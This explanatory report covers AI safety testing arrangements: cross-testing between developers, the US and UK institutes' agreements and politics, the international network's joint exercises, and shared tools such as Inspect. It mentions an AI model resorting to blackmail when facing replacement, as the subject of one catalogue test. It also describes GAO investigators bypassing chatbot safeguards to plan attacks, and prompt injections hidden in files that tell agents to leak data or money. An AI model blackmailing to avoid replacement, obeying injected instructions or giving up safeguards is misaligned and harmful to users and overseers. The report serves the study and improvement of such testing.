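Both companies reported improvements soon afterwards, but these are hard to credit to the exercise. OpenAI pointed to GPT-5, launched in early August 2025, which it said improved substantially on sycophancy, hallucination and misuse. Anthropic had tested the older models in June and early July, which left little time for its findings to shape the new one. OpenAI said these problems were already priorities and attributed the progress on misuse partly to a new training technique. It also released its first public tests of sycophancy with GPT-5, but did not say that Anthropic's work had prompted them.

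Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.1, which it tested after the exercise, showed significant progress on misuse and moderate progress on sycophancy. Anthropic had also changed the standing instructions in its products to reduce sycophancy. OpenAI's report contains no sycophancy test, so the work on sycophancy is very unlikely to have been a response to OpenAI's published results. The progress on misuse could have been a response to them, but Anthropic did not say that it was.

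The statements about better testing are vaguer. Anthropic said that the exercise had helped it improve its tools and find many ways to improve its evaluations, but did not name any of them. OpenAI said that more standardised software would make future rounds easier, but this was only a recommendation. Anthropic later released Petri, an open-source tool for automated testing of this kind, according to its *Alignment Science Blog*. However, Anthropic was already preparing to release test materials during the exercise, so it might well have published Petri anyway.

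Neither report links a specific change to the other company's findings, so the public evidence does not reach the fourth level, a changed decision or safeguard. Anthropic expected such closely coordinated work to remain a small part of its testing because it requires a lot of organising and skill with unfamiliar models. It thought publishing test materials would be easier to scale.

### The agreement discussed in 2026

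The two companies nevertheless considered a more formal arrangement. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* first reported this on 21 September 2026. According to the Korean broadcaster SBS's *오픈AI-앤트로픽, '서로 AI 모델 검증' 협약 추진*, the companies and their lawyers had worked earlier in the year on a legally binding agreement to look for flaws and hidden dangers in each other's models. Each would get API access to the other's commercial models and promise not to keep the other's data.

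There is no good evidence that OpenAI and Anthropic signed the cross-testing agreement. A person familiar with the talks did not know whether the companies had finished it before OpenAI's security incidents in the summer, and both companies declined to comment. Later accounts conflict. *OpenAI, Anthropic weigh cross-testing deal as AI safety concerns grow* (Rai, 2026) described the negotiations as continuing in late September. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) said the companies had abandoned the deal for unknown reasons, but it relied on a podcast's summary of the reporting. By early December, neither company appeared to have announced an agreement.

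AzerNEWS's *OpenAI said to have been nearing AI deal with Anthropic* reports that the proposed terms excluded unreleased models. Cross-testing on these terms would not have covered the unreleased OpenAI model that in July broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Elon Musk proposed in September that rival laboratories should review each other's models before release, which would cover such models but expose more commercial secrets. OpenAI has since promised some outside evaluators access to unreleased models, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. It may therefore find independent organisations easier to trust with them than a competitor.

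The promise not to keep data was probably meant to prevent distillation. If the promise covered transcripts, it would also make disputed results harder to check.

Legal liability may be a bigger obstacle than antitrust law. Musk said that if a company released a model after a rival had raised a red flag, "the liability in that case would be enormous". This could make companies take warnings seriously, but it also gives their lawyers a reason to avoid receiving any. Ehsan argues that this makes voluntary cross-testing unstable, because only the companies that take part create a written record of known risks. Compulsory testing would remove that difference, though Ehsan warns that two dominant companies could end up certifying each other without making their models much safer.

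## Testing agreements between developers and the US and UK institutes

The agreement that OpenAI and Anthropic discussed would have excluded unreleased models, but both companies already let governments test such models under voluntary agreements with the US CAISI and the UK AISI. A government institute does not compete with the developers, and it can bring in officials who know more about weapons and cyberattacks than a company's staff usually do. But it answers to politicians, who in 2026 intervened several times in decisions about who could see a model and what the public could learn about it.

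OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with the US centre, CAISI, since August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. The two older agreements also have new terms, which Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) describes as closer to the priorities of President Trump's AI Action Plan. CAISI did not say which terms had changed.

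### How an agreement works

NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the fullest official description of the agreements. A developer gives CAISI access to a model before release, often with safeguards reduced or removed, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do. CAISI then tests abilities that matter for national security and can keep assessing the model after release.

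Experts from elsewhere in government may take part in the tests. They also give CAISI regular feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, an interagency group on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. CAISI is the industry's main point of contact in the US government, so in principle a developer can deal with one office instead of several. The agreements also support testing in classified environments, which probably helps when a good test question would reveal weapons secrets.

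The agreements appear to place few duties on a developer once it has the test results. NIST says they support "voluntary product improvements", which suggests that a company could receive a worrying result and release the model anyway. NIST also does not say in its announcement how long before release a developer must hand over a model.

By May, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that were still unreleased. This is good evidence that developers hand over models rather than only signing agreements. It is weaker evidence about whether the results affect release decisions, because the total appears to include evaluations done after release, and a developer might have held back an unreleased model because of a bad result or simply not launched it yet.

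According to Geo News' *Microsoft, Google and xAI to give US government early access*, Microsoft will develop shared datasets and workflows with US government scientists for testing its systems, as well as sharing its models. It has signed a similar agreement with UK AISI. If the company and an institute use the same data and procedure, they can check each other's results and are less likely to argue about whether two scores are comparable, but the institute still needs held-out tests.

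### Public guidance and held-out tests

NIST also publishes guidance that any developer can use without signing an agreement, such as its draft guide to automated benchmark evaluations. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, July 2026) reports that the held-out tests in NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme cover selected areas.

CAISI has also worked with Scale AI on a held-out chemistry test called DualChem. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* explains that experts put together 600 dual-use questions, such as ones about a synthesis method that works equally well for a useful material and a dangerous one. Scale ran the test on roughly 30 frontier models, which generally answered about half the questions correctly. The best models answered about 67% correctly.

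The more useful finding for developers is that models usually answered even when they had recognised that a question could serve a harmful purpose. Scale's researchers had expected more refusals when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern. A developer could change how it trains its models to refuse and then ask for another test.

### Evidence of fixes

The strongest public evidence that the institutes' findings change safeguards comes from the developers. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each described fixes they had made after CAISI and UK AISI found flaws. These accounts reach the fourth level of evidence because they tie a change to a particular tester's work. Neither the Frontier Model Forum's statements nor the two companies' tests of each other clearly reach that level. The accounts are limited, however, because developers choose which cases to describe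 and have little reason to mention flaws they did not fix.

A later test found that safeguards could still be bypassed. In spring 2026, investigators from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, covertly tested whether Claude, Gemini, Grok and ChatGPT would help plan attacks. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* reports that all four refused some requests or applied other safeguards, such as suspending accounts. The investigators got past these protections and obtained usable information from each platform in less than 12 hours of testing. They combined it with outside sources and their own experience to make plans that GAO judged largely viable.

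OpenAI and Anthropic had by then been working with CAISI for well over a year, so the GAO result means that a list of repaired flaws is poor evidence that safeguards will stop a determined person. The work may still have been useful, because the safeguards might have been much weaker without it, and GAO agreed with Anthropic that there were too few trials for statistical significance. To get closer to the fifth level, an institute could run the same attacks, along with new ones, before and after a fix and publish how much longer they took afterward.

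### The voluntary framework of August 2026

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order that called for another route to early testing. Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026) explains that the order directed agencies to set up a voluntary framework for working with developers of "covered frontier models". Developers could give the government access to these models up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had reportedly proposed 90 days, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Some officials thought the order gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

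The administration finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). It is publicly known, however, that the framework is for testing the hacking abilities of advanced US models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*). The order also provides for a classified threshold for deciding which models the framework covers, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI.

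This secrecy makes it hard to tell whether companies have adopted the framework even nominally. The framework was still confidential in September, and CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say which companies took part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, volunteered that his company had submitted GPT-6 Astra for review and called the process "productive". Outsiders also cannot tell whether a model that skipped the review was above the threshold.

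It is also not entirely clear how voluntary the arrangement is. In June, the administration asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 only to a small set of government-approved partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the US government's first such request before a launch. The same month, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic restored access after weeks of negotiations.

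By July, the two companies needed explicit government approval for their lists of partners with access to their frontier models, according to a CNBC report relayed in The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access*. A White House official replied that the government does not approve releases and that participation is voluntary. That may be legally correct, but a developer that has just seen the government block a competitor's model has a strong incentive to cooperate.

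The order against Anthropic may also make developers less frank with governments. RUSI lists a disagreement over a possible jailbreak among the reasons for the order. There is no public sign that the government learned of the possible jailbreak through CAISI's testing. Still, developers will be less willing to discuss flaws with a government if they think it might respond by restricting sales.

### The dispute over UK access

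Britain's access to American models proved fragile in June, when the Commerce Department issued its order. The British government asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*. That dispute concerned British access in general, but a second one in September directly affected UK AISI, which routinely tests advanced models before their release.

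Politico first reported on 24 September that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to UK AISI until the US government had reviewed them, according to CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers*. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* adds that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director. A senior US official said that the government wanted to secure American systems before the companies shared the models with partners, and that this had been its policy for every new frontier model. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, whose account appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*.

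Anthropic had already withheld Claude Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI. It explained publicly that the model was available only to a set of US organisations. In its announcement of the model, quoted in *ΗΠΑ* on the Greek news site enikos.gr, the company said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners as soon as possible. Anthropic's account fits the White House's request, but the company declined to comment on Politico's report, and Bloomberg had reported that it gave UK AISI no explanation.

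UK AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee in September that the institute had tested OpenAI's flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, before its release. OpenAI also submitted Astra to the US government, so evidently both reviews can take place before a launch. The White House was asking to test first, not to be the only tester. But the order matters when time is short. If a developer hands over a model 30 days before release and the US review takes 25 of them, UK AISI has five days left to find a flaw and the developer has even less time to fix it.

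If CAISI was to do the American testing, the rule also gave priority to the institute with fewer resources. CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, an Associated Press story in La Nación. In April its director lost the job within days of being hired, and his replacement resigned after a few months. A developer that wants serious flaws found before launch would do better to have both institutes test its model than to rely on CAISI alone.

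The White House soon reversed its position. The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* cites an 11 October Telegraph report that American developers could again give UK AISI early access. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, announced that the UK had kept its pre-release access to the most powerful models. The Telegraph credited his lobbying, while Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles for bringing ministers and technology executives together. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that Narayan was confident about testing the latest generation of models, but warned that anyone who relies on another country's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

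The two newspaper reports appeared 17 days apart. Nobody announced a new law, a treaty or a test result that might explain the reversal, and the public accounts of it are almost entirely about diplomacy. British legislation could perhaps make testing a condition of selling a model in the UK, which would give UK AISI a firmer claim on the developers, but the US government could still forbid an American company to send an unreleased model abroad.

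### Confidential findings and public ones

In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told CAISI to pause its public reports on models while the administration implemented the executive order. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, links the decision to growing concern that advanced models could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was expected to continue its evaluations and its work with other agencies. By November it had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) but had not resumed publishing reports.

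There are two good arguments for confidentiality. First, describing how testers defeated a safeguard could help others defeat it too, especially before the developer has fixed it. Second, developers provide these models voluntarily, often without safeguards, and they may share less if every embarrassing result ends up in the news.

The candour argument is weaker than it looks. Google, Microsoft and xAI signed their agreements in May, when CAISI was still publishing reports, so the prospect of publication did not deter them. They may have expected a say in what CAISI published, but that would be a reason to negotiate the contents of reports rather than stop publishing them.

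One argument for publication is that outsiders cannot otherwise tell a thorough test from a poor one. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) argues that people should not accept consequential AI outputs entirely on "institutional faith". Much the same applies to the institutes' findings. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think closer ties might bring the centre more prominence and money. If the findings stay secret, the public cannot learn which side is right.

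Confidentiality also makes it harder for legislators to oversee the work. In August, members of Congress began asking why CAISI's reports had stopped. In Britain, Byrne complained to UK AISI that his House of Commons committee had waited almost two months for a reply to its meeting request (*Business and Trade Committee meeting*, 2026). The institute then offered a date when members would be away. The committee wanted evidence about AI and the workforce, not secret test results, so the problem may just have been poor administration.

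CAISI still publishes general advice. In October, it joined the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency in issuing ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and testing, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The practices draw partly on CAISI's experience of testing frontier models. Developers can learn from this advice, but outsiders cannot use it to judge whether a particular model is safe.

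GAO's report shows that an agency can publish findings without revealing how to carry out the attacks. GAO named the four platforms and described the overall results, but it withheld the prompts and methods and did not identify the platforms in its detailed findings. Customers therefore cannot tell which platform performed worst, although a ranking based on so few trials would have meant little.

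Once a model is on sale, CAISI and UK AISI could also state which version they tested, how long they had it, whether its safeguards were on, how many serious flaws they reported and how many of those the developer had fixed by launch. An attacker would learn very little from these facts. Developers might dislike disclosing the number of fixes, but that figure would best show whether the agreements change what developers release.

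## Joint tests by the international network of AI institutes

When CAISI and UK AISI both test a model before its release, the developer may receive two different scores and have to decide which to believe. Both institutes belong to an international network, and several of its members have studied this problem by running the same tests and comparing results. The network was formed in November 2024 and has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US.

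The network began as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES) in December 2025, after a meeting in San Diego. According to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, the change reflects the group's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The UK also became the Network's coordinator. MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’* (2025) emphasised the dropped word, but the new name suits the joint exercises, which had always focused more on how to test models than on whether any particular model was safe.

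### The first two exercises

In October and November 2024, the US, UK and Singaporean institutes tested Llama-3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes three public tests they used. GSM8K contains school maths problems, and SQuAD2.0 is a reading test that includes unanswerable questions to show whether a model will make up an answer. Only the US ran the third, MMMLU, which covers 14 languages. The institutes knew that GSM8K and SQuAD2.0 were probably too easy for such a model, but they mainly wanted to try out the procedure.

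| Institute | Maths, first result (%) | Maths, after debugging (%) | Reading (F1 score) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9 | 96.2 | 77.5 |
| UK | 94.8 | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| US | 96.4 | 96.4 | 82.7 |

All three institutes gave the model eight worked examples before each maths problem. The US and Singapore used the same eight, but their scores still differed by 6.5 percentage points. When the institutes exchanged code and logs, they found that their software extracted the final answer from the model's text differently and that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning. After Singapore updated its result, the largest gap was 1.6 points.

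The reading scores differed because the institutes had deliberately written different prompts. The US institute told the model to reason step by step and spent extra time improving the instructions, while the other two gave basic instructions. The US result on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, was 9.4 points above the UK's. The US score is probably a better guide to what a skilled user could get from the model, and the UK score to what a casual user would get.

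On the third test, the model did much worse in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili than in English. But the US supplied worked examples only in English, so the real gap may be smaller.

The second exercise tested how well models follow safety rules in different languages. The Australian Department of Industry's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025) lists Singapore, Japan and the UK as leaders and every other member except the US as a participant. The exercise used conversations, with a single model as the automated grader. The highest pass rates were about 99%. The models did worst on prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads.

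### Agents that leak data or help with fraud

The third exercise, in 2025, was the largest so far and tested AI agents, models that can use tools to carry out a task in several steps. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes two strands, one on data leaks and fraud and the other on cybersecurity. The US was again absent from the list of participants.

Singapore led the first strand. It ran the main tests with its Moonshot software and sent the transcripts to the other institutes, each of which graded transcripts in one to three languages. Kenya wrote ten fraud tasks, and most of the other tasks came from public benchmarks. The institutes translated the tasks from English into Farsi, French, Hindi, Japanese, Kiswahili, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Telugu.

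Some tasks were harmful, such as finding a fake passport, and the agent passed only if it refused. Others were harmless, but a file the agent had to open contained a prompt injection telling it to send away private data or money. In a third group, the task was harmless but a careless agent could still cause harm. For example, an agent asked to post tweets from a file might not notice that one contained a password. Refusing a harmless task counted as a failure.

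Model A, a large closed model, passed 46% of tasks on average, ranging from 33% to 57% across languages. Model B, a smaller model with open weights (anyone could download it), averaged 23%. The best results for particular risks were worse than those for the weakest category in the second exercise. This suggests that models are less safe as agents than in conversation, though the two exercises used different models and tasks.

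The pass rates also partly measure competence. In English, agents failed about 30% of harmless tasks because they could not carry them out. The Canadian researchers found that both models resisted prompt injections better in Farsi than in English, but suspected that the models were simply worse at following the injected instructions. The researchers expect models to become less safe in Farsi as they become more capable in the language.

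No language was consistently safest. English had the highest average pass rate, but Model B passed 35% of tasks in French and 24% in English. With 156 tasks per language and a single run of each, a difference of two percentage points is about three tasks.

### Agents that attempt cyberattacks

UK AISI led the second strand and ran these tests with Australia and the EU's AI Office. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) confirms the AI Office's role. Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse the results.

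The institutes gave two open models, E and F, "capture the flag" tasks, in which the agent must find hidden text by exploiting a weakness in a computer system. They used 40 professional-level tasks from CAISI's version of the Cybench benchmark and 79 from another benchmark, Intercode. The agents normally attempted each task ten times. The institutes then changed one setting at a time to see how the scores changed.

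The choice of benchmark mattered more than any of these settings. In one set of baseline runs, Model E solved 67.5% of the Intercode tasks and 10.5% of the Cybench tasks. Two institutes that used the same settings but different benchmarks could therefore report very different results for the same model's hacking ability.

### Why the same test gives different scores

Institutes that test the same model on the same benchmark in different languages first have to translate the tasks, and for agents they may also have to translate parts of the tools. If a translator changes a person's name in the task but not in the tool that looks it up, the tool fails and the agent appears less capable. Translators also adapt tasks to local life. The Hindi version of one task replaced the Kenyan payment service M-Pesa with Airtel Money, which made the task more realistic but slightly different.

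The institutes then write instructions for the model. Prompt wording made a large difference in the 2024 reading test but a smaller one here. When the institutes told the models to reason step by step, Model E's Intercode score fell from 67.5% to 62.0%, while Model F's fell by about one point. A statistical analysis of all the runs found no significant effect of prompts, so chance may explain part of these differences.

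The institutes also tested sampling settings, which govern how the model picks each word. The best known is temperature, which makes the output more random as it increases. When the institutes raised it from 0.55 to 1.15, Model E's average Intercode score fell by about 39%, but Model F's performance hardly changed. (Seah and colleagues swap the two models in their closing recommendations.) Model F was probably less affected because another setting restricted it to the 64 most likely options at each step. Two institutes can therefore use the same temperature and still sample differently if their other settings differ.

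The institutes also have to decide how many attempts to allow at each task and how to score the results. Model F solved 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks on some attempts and failed them on others. If one institute counts a task as solved when any of ten attempts succeeds, and another only when all ten do, the first will count all 45 of these tasks and the second none. Their scores will differ by 57 percentage points even if they use the same transcripts. Running more attempts made the average more certain, but the benefit levelled off after about five attempts.

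Tool access affected scores less than one might expect. When the institutes removed the tool for running Python programs, the agents often ran Python through the command line instead, which took far more tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes). On Intercode, Model E used 13 times as many tokens as before, and Model F used 120 times as many. An institute with a tight token limit might therefore have recorded failures where one with a higher limit recorded successes. In this exercise, though, doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens barely helped.

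Faults in the test environment can also lower scores. The instructions for one Intercode task were to open "encrypt.txt", but the file was called "encrypt.py", and this mismatch caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of such environment problems in 40% of Model F's failed attempts and 13% of Model E's. A more capable agent might have worked around them, so not all of these failures can be attributed to the environment alone.

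Finally, automated graders did not always agree with human graders. In the first strand, the better of two automated graders disagreed with the humans on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The automated graders were usually more lenient. For example, when an agent began a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, the humans failed it for partly complying, but some automated graders passed it because it had not finished the task.

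Human graders also disagreed over whether an agent may send someone's personal data to a doctor without removing the name, and over when to mark a result as impossible to assess. Even the published pass rate for Model A in English differs, at 57.1% in the Canadian analysis and 60% in the French one. Seah and colleagues do not explain the difference, but the French may have left out results that nobody could assess. If Model A passed 89 of 156 tasks, its score would be 57.1%, and leaving out eight such results would raise it to 60%.

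### Agreement on paper and changes in practice

The best evidence that members have changed how they test comes from the joint exercises. After the second exercise, they added another automated grader, translated the instructions given to the models as well as the tasks, and kept the automated grades off the human graders' sheet to avoid influencing their scores. These changes show that members used what they had learned, at least when they worked together.

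NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* records that in February 2026 the Network published a list of practices its members agreed on and questions they had not settled. The Network published its first full guide in July, when members met in Seoul. The guide is mainly for third-party evaluators and builds on NIST's draft guide to automated testing.

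The guide, NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), distinguishes between producing answers and grading them. Evaluators comparing models should always grade answers in the same way, but they may need to prompt each model differently to find out the best it can do. This would allow the different reading prompts of 2024, provided each institute explained its purpose. The guide also tells evaluators to check automated grades against human judgement on a representative sample and to record every change they make to a prompt.

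The guide leaves out red-teaming and tests of agents, although many of its practices also apply to agents. The 2025 exercise suggests that evaluators most need help with agents. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) says that members will pay particular attention to agents in their next guidance.

Members have also written separately about the unsettled questions. Canada's institute argues that evaluators should disclose as much as they can about their purpose and methods but withhold dangerous details, such as test data about biological weapons. France's institute advises evaluators with little time or money to ask first which decision a test will inform and which results would change that decision. An institute that followed this advice could more easily show later whether its tests had changed anything.

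None of this shows that the institutes now test differently when they work alone. UK AISI's statement that agreement on methods "should enhance comparability" is a prediction. The members also based the guide on their own work, so some may already have been following it. Repeating the 2024 exercise could test whether the guide has made a difference. Three institutes could each test a new model using the guide, without seeing each other's code, and publish their first results before correcting anything. If their maths scores were again more than six points apart, the guide would not have solved the problem.

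### The Paris call

On 9 November 2026, a group of governments and companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, a declaration that relies partly on the Network's work. ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that they promised to set up a common framework for evaluating and managing the risks of advanced models. Evaluations would focus on cyberattacks, on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and on loss of control over AI systems. The signatories would publish non-sensitive results in standard formats and collect them in a public repository.

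Developers promised to disclose their models' abilities, limitations and known risks, let qualified independent experts evaluate the models, and build in ways to shut them down. They also agreed to develop and follow common technical standards, according to BetaKit. Governments promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale damage and to set up confidential channels for whistleblowers.

The original signatories included six countries: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) also lists four civil society groups and ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. The US, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

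Only two of the Network's ten members, Canada and France, were on that list. According to *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, the British and Japanese leaders and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, attended the meeting, but their countries did not sign. Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?* counts Japan among the first endorsers, but the Canadian government's list does not include it. Singapore, which ran most of the Network's tests on leaks and fraud, is also missing from the government's list. These countries can still share their methods through the Network, but they have not promised to put results in the repository.

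The declaration is not binding. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs a centre for law and technology at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had no objection to its contents but that it would never work without regulators to follow up. The French presidency's statement included no timetable or penalties, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). The repository should be the easiest promise to check, because anyone will be able to see whether it exists and which companies' models are missing.

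## Shared test software and catalogues of evaluations

A public repository of results, like the one the Paris signatories promised, is useful only if readers can find out how each tester arrived at a score. The international network's joint tests showed that small differences in code and settings can easily change the result. Testers can avoid some of these differences by using the same software. In May 2024, UK AISI released its test software, Inspect, as open-source code that anyone can read, use and modify.

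### How Inspect represents a test

In Inspect, a test is a "task" with three parts. The dataset is a table of questions, each with a correct answer or guidance for grading. The solver gets an answer from the model, and the scorer grades it. The simplest solver only sends the question to the model, while a more elaborate one might let the model work at a command line for many turns. Inspect writes a log of each run.

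The UK AI Security Institute's *Tutorial* includes a task with one question, in which the model must name the capital of Australia. The dataset contains the question, the answer "Canberra" and a hint that the city is not Sydney or Melbourne and starts with C. The question includes a note that the model may ask for help. If the model asks, the solver adds the hint to the conversation and tries again. The scorer then compares the final answer with "Canberra".

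Suppose one model answers correctly at once and another needs the hint. Both score 100%, so a table of results would show no difference between them. The log contains the conversation as well as the score, so a colleague who receives it can see how much help each model had.

Keeping the three parts separate makes tests easier to reuse. A researcher can run the same task on another company's model by changing a few words in a command, or keep the dataset and try a better solver. But the tester's choices can still affect the scores. In another of the tutorial's examples, a model grades short answers about computer security, such as how to store passwords. Unless the tester names a different grader, the model under test grades its own answers. Two organisations could run the same task on the same model and get different scores because only one changed the default.

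A companion package can search the logs for refusals, signs that a model recognised it was being tested, and faults in the test environment.

### The Inspect Evals catalogue

Before there was a shared catalogue, organisations often wrote their own versions of the same benchmarks. The UK AI Security Institute argued that this duplicated work and left too little of the code peer-reviewed. In 2024 it set up Inspect Evals with Arcadia Impact and the Vector Institute to collect ready-made tests in one place. Generality Labs, a London non-profit, now maintains the catalogue.

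Volunteers wrote many of the tests. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025) reports more than 70 community-contributed evaluations by July 2025. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, who wrote the paper, had spent eight months maintaining them and organised contributors into cohorts. The latest count is more than 120 evaluations containing over 200 tasks. They range from school maths problems to a scenario that tests whether a model will resort to blackmail when it faces replacement.

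On 8 May 2026, Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Its *About the Register* explains that the tests needed conflicting versions of other software, and that reviewing every submission thoroughly took too much work. Contributors now keep the code in their own public repositories and submit a short file that points to it. Inspect Evals has thus become less of a platform and more of a registry, in the terms used earlier.

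The file must identify one exact version of the code, so an author's later edits do not silently change what users run. Automated checks confirm that this version exists and that the entry does not duplicate another. For new entries and important changes, Anthropic's Claude also reads the code. According to Inspect Evals, Claude checks that the test can run, matches its description and does nothing malicious, such as stealing passwords or mining cryptocurrency. A human maintainer can overrule Claude's objections but not the automated checks.

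None of these checks establishes that a test measures what it claims to measure. Contributors previously had to meet standards for validity and scoring, but these are only advisory for the register. The maintainers plan to show users how well each entry meets them. Making the standards advisory lets people share tests sooner but leaves more of the checking to users, so a regulator should not treat a listing as an endorsement.

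The older standards in Inspect Evals' *Technical Contribution Guide* are still useful for choosing a test. They give priority to established evaluations that remain difficult for leading models. Another criterion is a published result from at least one frontier model, so that reviewers can check whether a new implementation gives a similar score.

### Changing and retiring tests

Each task in the shared package has a version label such as 3-A. Under the rules in Inspect Evals' *Task Versioning*, the number goes up when a change could make new scores incomparable with old ones. The letter changes when users have to run the task differently.

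Inspect Evals' *Comparing Evaluation Results Over Time* uses made-up scores on MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, to show how a change in the evaluation's version can distort a comparison between models. In the example, GPT-4o makes valid submissions 90.9% of the time on version 3, and GPT-5 95.5% of the time on version 4, which allows more time. When GPT-4o is also run on version 4, it reaches 92.0%, and the gap shrinks from 4.6 percentage points to 3.5. The standard errors are about 4 to 6 points, so even the remaining gap could easily be due to chance.

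A tester can avoid this mistake by running the old model on the new version or the new model on the old version. Either run costs money, especially for tests of agents. Readers who see the label at least know that the newer model may not account for the whole difference.

The Inspect Evals catalogue has clear rules for changing a test but apparently none for retiring one. When a copyright complaint led to the removal of MATH, a dataset of 12,500 competition problems, its entry stayed in the catalogue with a note added. The catalogue also still lists old tests whose questions many models have probably seen. Keeping them helps researchers reproduce earlier work, but newcomers may not know which ones are no longer informative.

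### Open and hidden questions

Anyone can check an open test, but contamination can inflate its scores. Suppose a model can solve 60% of a test's questions and has also memorised the answers to a random quarter of them. It gets the memorised quarter right and 60% of the rest, so its score is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.60, or 70%. Someone who sees only the score cannot tell that memorisation raised it by ten percentage points.

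AILuminate, a safety benchmark from MLCommons, tests how chat systems respond in twelve categories of hazard, including violent crime, privacy and specialised advice on subjects such as health. It hides about half its prompts to keep developers from training their systems on them. According to MLCommons' *Robust Assessment Standard*, suppliers wrote more than twice as many prompts as the test needed, and MLCommons then divided them into a practice set and a hidden official set.

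Each set has about 12,000 prompts per language, and MLCommons offers the test in English and French. Developers can freely download a tenth of the practice set and request the rest. A group of specialised models judges the responses, and MLCommons publishes an overall grade and one for each hazard. MLCommons released grades for 13 systems with the first full version.

Developers can also take an online practice test, which uses about half of the full set of prompts and the same private evaluator as the official test. MLCommons' *Technical Users* allows them to use the results internally but not to publish them under the MLCommons name. This makes it harder for a company to advertise its highest practice score as an official grade. But the company can still adjust its model until the practice score improves, which may not make the model safer for real users.

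When test questions are hidden, outsiders also have to trust whoever keeps them. The network's researchers found the misnamed file in their cyber test because they could examine the task and the logs, which outsiders cannot do with a hidden test. MLCommons is partly an industry group, so some of its member companies have an interest in the grades. NIST's AI Technology Evaluation programme avoids that conflict by putting a government body in charge of the hidden data, but outsiders must then trust the government.

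Questions can leak during the test itself. If a developer runs the model on its own servers, the prompts pass through them and the developer could keep copies. Google DeepMind is trying out a technical solution. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes tests in cryptographically secure environments, which are meant to prevent a model from being exposed to the questions in advance. The term "double-blind" suggests that the system would also protect the developer's secrets. It would not make a badly written question valid, even if it worked perfectly.

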